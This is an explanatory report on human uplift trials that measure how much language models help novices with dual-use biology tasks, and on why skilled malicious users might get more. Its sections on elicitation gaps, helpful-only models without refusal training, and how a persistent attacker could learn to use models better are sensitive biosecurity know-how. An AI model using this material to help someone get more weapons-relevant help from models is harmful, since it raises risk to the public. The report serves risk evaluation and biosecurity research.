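# Uplift measured in human trials and the uplift available to skilled malicious users

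## What does an uplift trial measure, and why might a skilled attacker get more?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that estimates *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than similar people do without it. Researchers give the model to some participants but not others, then compare how well the two groups do. The method comes from medicine, where randomized controlled trials test treatments. AI developers and governments now use it to study whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons.

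Developers used to rely more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers by itself. In early 2025, models began to outscore specialists on biology benchmarks. Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recalled in February 2026 that one OpenAI model had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such a score does not show whether a person with little training could use the model's knowledge to get results. A trial with human participants tests that directly.

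The field is young, and its studies vary in subject, purpose and size. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, about 16 studies in total. Six of the studies concerned biology, and seven aimed at least partly to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

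### How a trial runs

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they choose stand-ins, such as students or professionals, and try to match them to the attackers they have in mind on the traits that seem to matter. They then randomly assign each recruit to one of two groups, called arms. The AI arm gets the model and usually the internet as well, while the control arm gets only the internet. Because assignment is random, the arms should match on average in education, patience, talent and anything else that affects the result. If the AI arm then scores higher by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

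Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) split 153 novices into groups with and without an LLM for eight weeks of laboratory work, and staff graded the samples blind. Because making a dangerous agent would be unsafe, researchers substitute a similar but harmless task or ask for a written plan. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted people who had run uplift studies. Many of them were highly doubtful that written exercises resemble a realistic route to a weapon.

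Participants in an internet-only control arm can open a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug outside the clinic. Search engines also now put AI answers above their results, so researchers have to block those answers. The attackers of greatest concern are persistent and highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to pay participants for reaching milestones as well as for their hours. But bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

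Uplift is always relative to what the comparison group had. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on a programming task, had no arm without AI. Participants worked with one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and those with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours the performance that the others reached in eight. That 1.8-fold speed-up is the gain from a better model over an already useful one. Anthropic, by contrast, measures uplift in its biological and chemical tests against the tools that people had in 2023. Either comparison can be the right one, but their results can't be compared directly.

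Researchers use the word "uplift" loosely, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template sentence for reporting it. The template states the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its margin of error, the comparison group and the study period, then identifies where generalizing the result would need more evidence. That last part is the important one for most biological trials, because their participants are recruits, while safety decisions concern attackers.

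### Elicitation and safeguards

Two people with the same model can get very different help from it. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computation or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a user or a test gets from a model and the performance the best known method would get.

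Participants may get less from a model for mundane reasons, such as not realizing that a chatbot accepts photographs of a failed experiment. The researchers whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed often saw participants in the AI arm use the models less than expected, though some saw participants rely on the chatbot and forget that they could also search the web. Access to several models can help, since a user can have one check another's work. Software built around a model can also help, as can an interface that people find pleasant to use. Some trials begin with a few hours of training in AI use, which narrows the differences between participants but doesn't make them experts.

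Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that block dangerous answers. Refusals lower recruits' scores for reasons unrelated to what the model knows, so developers often run trials on a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to comply with requests, without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in 2026, still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. But recruits with a helpful-only model generally have an advantage over an attacker who must first get past the safeguards of the public version.

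### Kinds of attacker

Attackers differ widely in skill and resources. A lone novice has little or no training in the field and nobody to ask. A trained individual has a relevant degree or some laboratory experience. An expert team has specialists, money and equipment, and may lack only a rare piece of knowledge.

Developers' risk thresholds roughly follow these lines. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help with known types of weapon for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, which puts them between the lone novice and the trained individual. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and a well-resourced team. A model crosses CB-2 if it would let the team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists. A model may be unable to replace such a specialist and still save the team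 a great deal of work. Anthropic concluded that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but still thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Uplift for skilled attackers is hard to study, mostly for practical reasons. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and, as Righetti pointed out, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. A novice trial measures uplift for only one kind of attacker, and researchers can't directly infer the uplift for other kinds from its results.

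A *skilled attacker* here is a malicious user with expertise in the field, in using AI, or in both, and with time to persist. The two kinds of expertise need not go together. An AI company's employee may handle a model far better than most attackers would and know no virology, while a virologist may have used models only for simple tasks such as correspondence. But the two interact, because knowing the field is part of using a model well. When Anthropic had people probe Mythos 5.1 for dangerous uses, those who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. The company's own science fellows found that they had to draw on knowledge of their subject just to ask questions that got useful answers.

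### Realized and available uplift

A recruit's score depends on the person, the model and how the person uses it. In symbols:

score with the model = S(person, model, use)

score without the model = S(person, none)

Righetti wrote for METR that trials like the one run by Active Site, the laboratory group behind Hong and colleagues' study, yield a single result that reflects both "a model's maximum capability and participants' ability to use it". We can't tell from a low score in the AI arm alone whether the model had little to offer or had plenty to offer that participants didn't get out of it.

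He gave two reasons to suspect that trials underestimate uplift. Many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and outsiders can take months to build the tools and techniques that make a new model more useful, by which time the trial is over. But he thought nobody yet knows whether trials over- or underestimate real-world effects. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know about future use, but a trial only measures current use. The gap between the two also depends on the model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

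With the score written this way, two definitions follow.

**Realized uplift** = the average, over all recruits, of S(recruit, model, the recruit's own use) − S(recruit, none)

**Available uplift** = S(attacker, model, best possible use) − S(attacker, none)

A trial estimates realized uplift by subtracting the control arm's mean score from the AI arm's. The result is an average because no recruit can attempt the task fresh both with the model and without it. Realized uplift can be zero, or negative if the model misleads people. Available uplift is what a particular attacker would gain from the best possible use of the model. It cannot be negative, because a user who would do better without the model can ignore it. A trial can find no realized uplift even when available uplift is large, though such a finding is not evidence that it is large. Researchers cannot observe the best possible use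 directly. They can have experts try to get as much help from the model as they can, but whether the result is an upper bound is a separate question.

The distance between the two quantities splits into two parts:

available uplift − realized uplift = (the recruits' average elicitation gap) + (the attacker's available uplift − the recruits' average available uplift)

The elicitation gap here is measured against the best possible use, so it is never negative. People who argue that trials understate uplift usually have this gap in mind. The rest of the sum reflects the difference between the trial participants and the attacker. It can be positive, because a skilled attacker may be able to exploit advice that a novice cannot follow, or negative, because the attacker may already know most of what the model could provide.

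The following scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, are invented to show how this works.

| Person and use of the model | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recruit, own use | 10 | 25 | 15 (realized) |
| Average recruit, best use | 10 | 40 | 30 (available) |
| Trained attacker, best use | 40 | 75 | 35 (available) |
| Expert attacker, best use | 80 | 85 | 5 (available) |

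The recruits could have gained 15 more points from the model than they did, so the trial understated what it could do for them. The trial understated the trained attacker's uplift by 20 points, which is those 15 plus 5 for the difference between the recruits and the attacker. But the trial's figure of 15 points overstated the expert's uplift, which was only 5 points even with perfect use of the model. Poor elicitation among recruits is therefore not enough to show that a trial understates every attacker's uplift.

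### Uplift and attained capability

The column of scores with the model shows *attained capability*, the level a person reaches with the model's help. It can be higher for someone who gets less uplift. The average recruit goes from 10 to 25, an uplift of 15 points. The expert goes from 80 to 85, an uplift of 5 points, but is still by far the more dangerous of the two.

Who gained more depends on how the gain is measured. If the scores are percentage chances of success, the recruit's chance of failure falls from 90% to 75%, a cut of one sixth, while the expert's falls from 20% to 15%, a cut of one quarter. Measured by the proportional cut in failure, the expert gained more. Published trials report differences, ratios and hours saved, so differences between their results partly reflect the measures used.

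The effect of a gain on risk depends on whether it lifts someone to the score an attack requires. If an attack needs a score of at least 70 to work, the recruit fails with or without the model, even at best use. The expert succeeds either way, so the danger from the expert existed before the model did. Only the trained attacker reaches 70 because of the model, and a trial on novices includes nobody like that. If the attack needs a score of only 20, the average recruit also reaches it with the model. Since there are far more novices than experts, the realized uplift may then be the figure that matters most, even though it looks modest.

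The claim that trials understate uplift is separate from the claim that they understate risk, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Uplift is the gain a model makes possible for a given attacker. Estimating risk also requires knowing how capable attackers are to begin with, how much capability an attack requires, how many people might try, and how much of the danger existed without the model. A trial could understate the uplift of an attacker who would fail even with the model's help. It could also overstate an expert's uplift without measuring how capable that expert is.

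Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed this divergence. Ten biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defense, used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Specialists in virology and biological defense who used the same model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. They attained a higher capability, but this is weak evidence of what the model added, because Anthropic assumed such experts could already find credible routes. It based its judgment mainly on the specialists' ratings of how much the model had added. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time.

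## How much of a model's ability do participants leave unused?

To find out whether a trial's participants used a model badly, researchers can also give the questions to a *standalone model*, with no participant choosing or editing its answers. If the model alone outscores the participants who had access to it, they could have scored higher by copying its answers.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for biology in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Most of them worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer. Participants answered questions and wrote code but did no laboratory work.

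### Design and headline result

The study had 57 participants, all novices in biology, in two cohorts. Ten participants, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology or film, worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between doing tasks with and without the models, which evens out differences in ability between people. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on the coding and design problems, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one arm. Some people in both cohorts had already tested language models or practised writing prompts.

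Participants in the AI arm could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use Claude Opus 4 from halfway through, when Anthropic released it. Once an hour, they could ask Gemini Deep Research to search the web and write a report. These 2025 models are well behind those of late 2026. The control arm had ordinary web search, with Google's AI summaries switched off. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest virology problem. Participants recorded their best guess and their confidence every 30 minutes.

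The questions came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions on which an OpenAI model had beaten most virologists. On this test and two others, several of the listed statements can be true, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, so a random guess has between a 1 in 16 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being correct, which helps explain why the control arm scored so low.

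Zhang and colleagues' headline is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. The figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 5% chance gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or a chance of roughly 18%. This is close to the paper's figures, where accuracy rises from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment, so participants with models were right about three and a half times as often. The odds ratio differs more from the ratio of accuracies on easier questions. Someone who starts at 50% and improves by the same odds ratio reaches 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5%, that range gives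 final accuracies of about 12% to 27%.

Assisted novices outscored the control arm on seven of the eight benchmarks. The largest difference was on one of the three coding tasks in ABC-Bench, where assisted novices averaged 0.778 and the control arm averaged 0.167. On another of the three, both arms scored zero. The only benchmark without a gain was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour problem, where assisted novices scored 0.534 and the control arm scored 0.582, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given both arms the published paper the problem is based on, and they suspect that this left little for the models' help to add.

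### Assisted novices and standalone models

The table gives mean scores from 0 to 1. A dash means the paper either shows the score only in a plot or does not report it.

| Benchmark | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
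| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 (best) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.633 (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.211 (best), 0.107 (average) |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

Novices with models scored about half as high as the best model working alone on the molecular biology test, and two thirds as high on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. They matched the average model on the pathogen test and beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

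The shortfall on the molecular biology test also changes how the novices compare with experts. Novices with models scored 0.253, below the experts' 0.325, but they would have scored well above the experts if they had copied out the best model's answers. A developer whose threshold is expert-level performance would conclude that the novices' actual score falls short of it and that the model's answers exceed it.

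Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert data, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. With equal time, the experts might have done better. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

### Is the comparison fair?

Conditions varied across the models in the last column, and some of the differences helped them while others hurt them.

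The researchers identified the best model after seeing the scores, whereas participants had to choose among the models beforehand. The highest of several scores is also partly luck. Suppose five models each answer 40 questions once, with an independent 45% chance of getting each question right. The highest of the five scores will average about 54%. That 9-point advantage is well under half of the 24-point gap on the molecular biology test, and it would probably be smaller in practice, because the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. So luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But models also differ in real ability, and a novice has little basis for telling which one is best at molecular biology.

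Comparing participants with the average model avoids this problem, since a person who picked a model at random and copied its answer would get the average score. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI behind the study, says in its summary only that the best standalone model often beat assisted novices. The paper supports a somewhat stronger claim. An appendix describes Long-Form Virology as one of two benchmarks on which assisted novices outscored the average model. The printed scores show three, counting a lead of 0.002 on the pathogen test. Either count implies that the average model did at least as well as assisted novices on most of the other benchmarks.

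On the multiple-choice tests, the standalone models probably had worse conditions than the participants. The researchers gave the models each question with no worked examples, and the paper mentions web access and tools for standalone models only on Long-Form Virology. Participants had web access, more than an hour, and several models to compare. They used Deep Research on 37.5% of tasks. A model with the same resources might have scored higher, so the gap on these tests may understate how much better participants could have done.

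Long-Form Virology is close to useless for this purpose. Four models attempted each part ten times, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts. Each refusal counted as zero, so the average reflects the models' safeguards as well as their ability. The models also had to find the relevant literature themselves, while participants received the key paper. For the last part, the researchers accidentally left a required element out of the participants' instructions, then graded people on seven criteria and models on ten. Because of these problems, the fact that assisted novices beat the average model shows little about whether people add anything to what a model can do alone.

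The main evidence that participants improve on the model's answers comes from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers take it as a sign that back-and-forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 questions from the exam, with one participant on each. The participants' score of 0.278 corresponds to five right answers. Four would have given 0.222, almost the same as the best model's 0.211. Some participants also found exam questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that benchmark early. Since participants could search the web, their advantage may also have come partly from the search engine. The result is consistent with people improving on the model's answers, but 18 questions are too few to establish that they did.

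The evidence about people is also limited. The written and multiple-choice tests covered about 200 questions, but the same ten people answered all of them, so a few individuals' habits could account for much of the result. Participants earned $28 an hour with no bonus for right answers. The researchers thought this would discourage cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to work for the last few points. Participants could also stop once they felt they were no longer making progress.

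With these reservations, a standalone score gives a rough lower bound on how much participants lost. Pasting in a question and copying the answer is one way of using a model, so the best possible use must be at least as good:

elicitation gap ≥ standalone score − assisted participants' score

For the molecular biology test the right-hand side is 0.24, and for LAB-Bench it is 0.21, if the participant knows which model to ask. On the pathogen test it is slightly below zero for the average model, so the comparison doesn't show a gap, though there may still be one. People can sometimes improve on the best standalone answer, so the standalone score is not an upper limit. The bound also applies only to questions that somebody has already written out, whereas a novice with a real project has to work out what to ask and which details matter.

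### The same shortfall outside biology

Earlier studies in other fields had found that people did worse than the models they used, sometimes by a much wider margin. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial with 1,298 members of the British public, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) and later published in *Nature Medicine*. Participants read short medical scenarios, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than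 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The Oxford participants got no uplift from a very capable model, while the biology novices gained a great deal but still left much of their models' ability unused. All three models in the Oxford study are now old, and its participants were members of the public with no particular reason to be good at prompting.

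*ChatBench* (2025) compared users alone, AI alone and users with AI on benchmark questions, and found that a model's standalone score mostly did not predict how much it helped. Where the score for users with AI fell between the other two, it was significantly higher than that of users alone and significantly lower than that of the AI alone. Across questions, the correlation between the AI's own accuracy and the improvement in users' accuracy was only about 0.26, so the AI's accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in improvement. Even a formula using both the AI's accuracy and the unaided users' accuracy predicted the combined result only moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 when people first answered by themselves and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI. A large difference between two models could also shrink considerably when people used them. A developer therefore can't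 estimate an uplift trial's result by running the benchmark and subtracting a fixed amount for human error.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly reflect a time before people routinely worked with chatbots. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person received an algorithm's output and then made the final decision. The tasks included spotting fake reviews and classifying images.

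Vaccaro and colleagues compared these different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

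Two experiments used the same interface, and in both the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Participants in the review task gained 14 of the 18 points they could have gained by always accepting the AI's verdict. In the bird task, always accepting it would have made participants 8 points less accurate than they were alone.

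The shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests is what we would expect from the older research, because a novice answering virology questions with a frontier model is in a similar position to the people judging hotel reviews. The meta-analysis also gives some reason to treat open-ended work differently. When people chose among fixed options, they and the AI together scored 0.27 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, but they scored 0.19 higher when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain is estimated from only 34 effects and could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Planning an attack is more like the creation tasks than a multiple-choice test, so the loss may not apply to it.

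### Why people get less than the model offers

Zhang and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from *under-reliance*, which means giving a model's answers less weight than their accuracy deserves. They used a language model to label what participants described in their written notes. By these labels, 83.1% of participants in the AI arm tried at least once to verify a model's output, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to score higher.

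The labels record that a participant checked something but not whether the check helped, so the study does not show that novices looked things up and replaced right answers with wrong ones. Checking can also correct mistakes. The notes of people with models described fixing a major error more often than the notes of people without them, by an estimated 37 percentage points, though the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. The paper also describes participants as generally quite deferential, which is some evidence against under-reliance as the main explanation. Deference may be correlated with high scores only because the models happened to be right on the questions where people deferred.

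There are two places where a participant can lose points. The conversation may never produce the right answer, or it may produce it and the participant may submit something else. If *q* is the chance that the models give the participant a right answer, *k* the chance that the participant then keeps it, and *r* the chance of ending up right without having received it, then

score = q × k + (1 − q) × r

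Assisted novices scored 0.253 on the molecular biology test. For simplicity, we can assume that they never reached the right answer after their conversations produced a wrong one, so *r* is zero. If their conversations produced right answers 49% of the time, as the best standalone model did, they must have discarded about half of those answers. If they instead kept every right answer they saw, their conversations produced one only 25% of the time. The scores are therefore consistent with under-reliance explaining all of the gap between the novices and the standalone model, or none of it.

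Someone who discards good answers needs to trust the model more, while someone who rarely gets a good answer needs to ask better questions or choose a better model. The second problem was possible here, since participants spread their messages over many models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a third of the messages, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4. The study's platform logged every query except those to Deep Research, so researchers could in principle count how often a model gave a right answer that the participant didn't submit. Bean and colleagues did examine the conversations in their own study, and found both problems. People often gave the chatbot too little information, and their final answers sometimes omitted a relevant condition that it had named.

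It is hard for people who do not know a subject to judge when to trust a model. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are less accurate than an algorithm are also poor judges of when to overrule it, which would explain why the hotel-review judges lost points and the bird spotters gained them. The biology participants' confidence ratings are consistent with this. When people in the AI arm said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control arm. Someone who is wrong that often when certain has little basis for deciding whether to accept a model's answer.

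Some participants may have asked for the wrong kind of help. When asked what had been most useful, participants named explanations of concepts in 35% of responses, finding information in 25%, and spotting errors in only 12%. Yet Zhang and colleagues think that error correction may account for more of the improvement than explanations do. One participant complained that a model looked for the best answer when the task was to find every right one. That misunderstanding can reduce a good answer's score to zero on a test that gives no credit for a partly correct list. Refusals seem to have mattered less, at least outside Long-Form Virology, since 89.6% of participants gave no sign in their notes of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

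Practice might remove some of these losses. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis to see what chance participants had to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. People with AI tended to do worse than the better of the person and the AI alone when they got no feedback, by 0.17, and slightly better when they did, by 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative.

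The pattern was stronger where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the combination of person and AI tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse by 0.31. An explanation may make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people may learn how far to trust explanations only by finding out whether the answers were correct. Berger and colleagues stress that these are comparisons between different studies, which may differ in other ways. None of the experiments varied feedback alone.

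The biology participants were much like people in the experiments without feedback. The staff who ran the sessions did not have the correct answers for most of the benchmarks, so they could not have told participants how they were doing. Scores in the AI arm rose with time on most of the benchmarks, while the control arm's stayed roughly flat, but improving within a task did not give participants experience of when the models are right.

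An attacker with time to persist could get that experience, for instance by trying the models on questions with known answers. An attacker could also learn from published benchmark results that models outscore novices on such questions, which is reason enough to defer to them. Neither step takes expertise in biology, so much of the ability that these participants left unused on well-posed questions would be easy for someone else to use. Berger and colleagues note that learning is harder where feedback is slow or noisy, and in laboratory work it is often both. Whether poor use of the models also held people back in the laboratory is a separate question, because a novice there has to carry out the advice as well as obtain it.

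## Did poor use of the models explain the weak result of the largest laboratory trial?

Novices answering biology questions at a computer gained a great deal from language models, although the models alone often outscored the novices using them. Novices gained much less in the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which Hong and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. If the participants used the models badly, a skilled user could have got more from the same models. But the models may also have given bad advice, and some laboratory work depends on manual skill that advice can't supply.

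### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

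The laboratory had all the necessary equipment, but participants got only a goal for each task. They had to find a procedure and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus on top of their hourly pay for completing the protocol.

Participants in the AI arm could switch between any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that block dangerous answers were off. All participants, including those later in the control arm, first took a four-hour course in using language models. The course covered prompting, images, documents and ways to guard against invented answers, but its examples did not come from the study's tasks.

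The table gives the share of each arm that completed each task. The ratio is the AI arm's share divided by the control arm's.

| Task | With models | Without models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
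| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Hong and colleagues named the outcome in the last row as their main one before the trial began. Nine people achieved it, four in the AI arm and five in the control arm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, says that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead.

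Cell culture gave the best evidence of a benefit. The increase in success rate from 55.3% to 68.8% narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the success rate rose from 62.5% to 79.7%, which was significant (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. Participants in the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts.

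Participants with models tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm completed each step, except the last one in cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical analysis of how far each person got gave an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task.

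After seeing how few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a doubling.

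### A small trial and a large surprise

The trial was too small for the success rates it turned out to have. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the control arm did. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

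Low statistical power does not explain why the trial failed to find the larger effects that many people had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. At that rate, about 21 people in the AI arm would have succeeded, but only four did.

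The result was surprising partly because forecasters overestimated the novices themselves. The control arm, which worked without models, also did about half as well as the median forecaster predicted. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without models and 40% with them, but the ratio of those forecasts, 1.33, is almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. There were only 17 virologists, so the match may be luck. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, with forecasts of 8% and 16%, but they expected the models to double the novices' chances.

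The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. So they thought the trial measured something relevant to risk, though a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate.

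They expected a repeat to find less. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### Signs that participants used the models badly

Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than any single website. But individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

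About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, such as a photograph of a failed experiment. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because Hong and colleagues could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. The records from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, did not include files. It is also unclear whether this was a missed opportunity. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, cited the 40% in his article for METR as an example of people being slow to learn what AI can do, but thought more data were needed to know whether images help.

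The best evidence of poor use comes from molecular cloning, the only task on which the AI arm did worse than the control arm. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. Cloning also required them to analyze DNA sequences and choose specific materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about these steps. The AI arm first requested materials sooner than the control arm did, but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors or asked a more precise question, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't do either.

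Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organization RAND, later reviewed the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where the cloning attempts went wrong. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them. This planning can be done entirely on a computer, so poor manual skill cannot explain a mistake in it.

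The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials and only 12 of those succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones.

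Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked. Some of them would probably have failed at the bench even with a workable plan, but the counts show that a lack of manual skill was not the only thing holding novices back. The counts cover only the AI arm, so they don't show whether people with only the internet planned any better.

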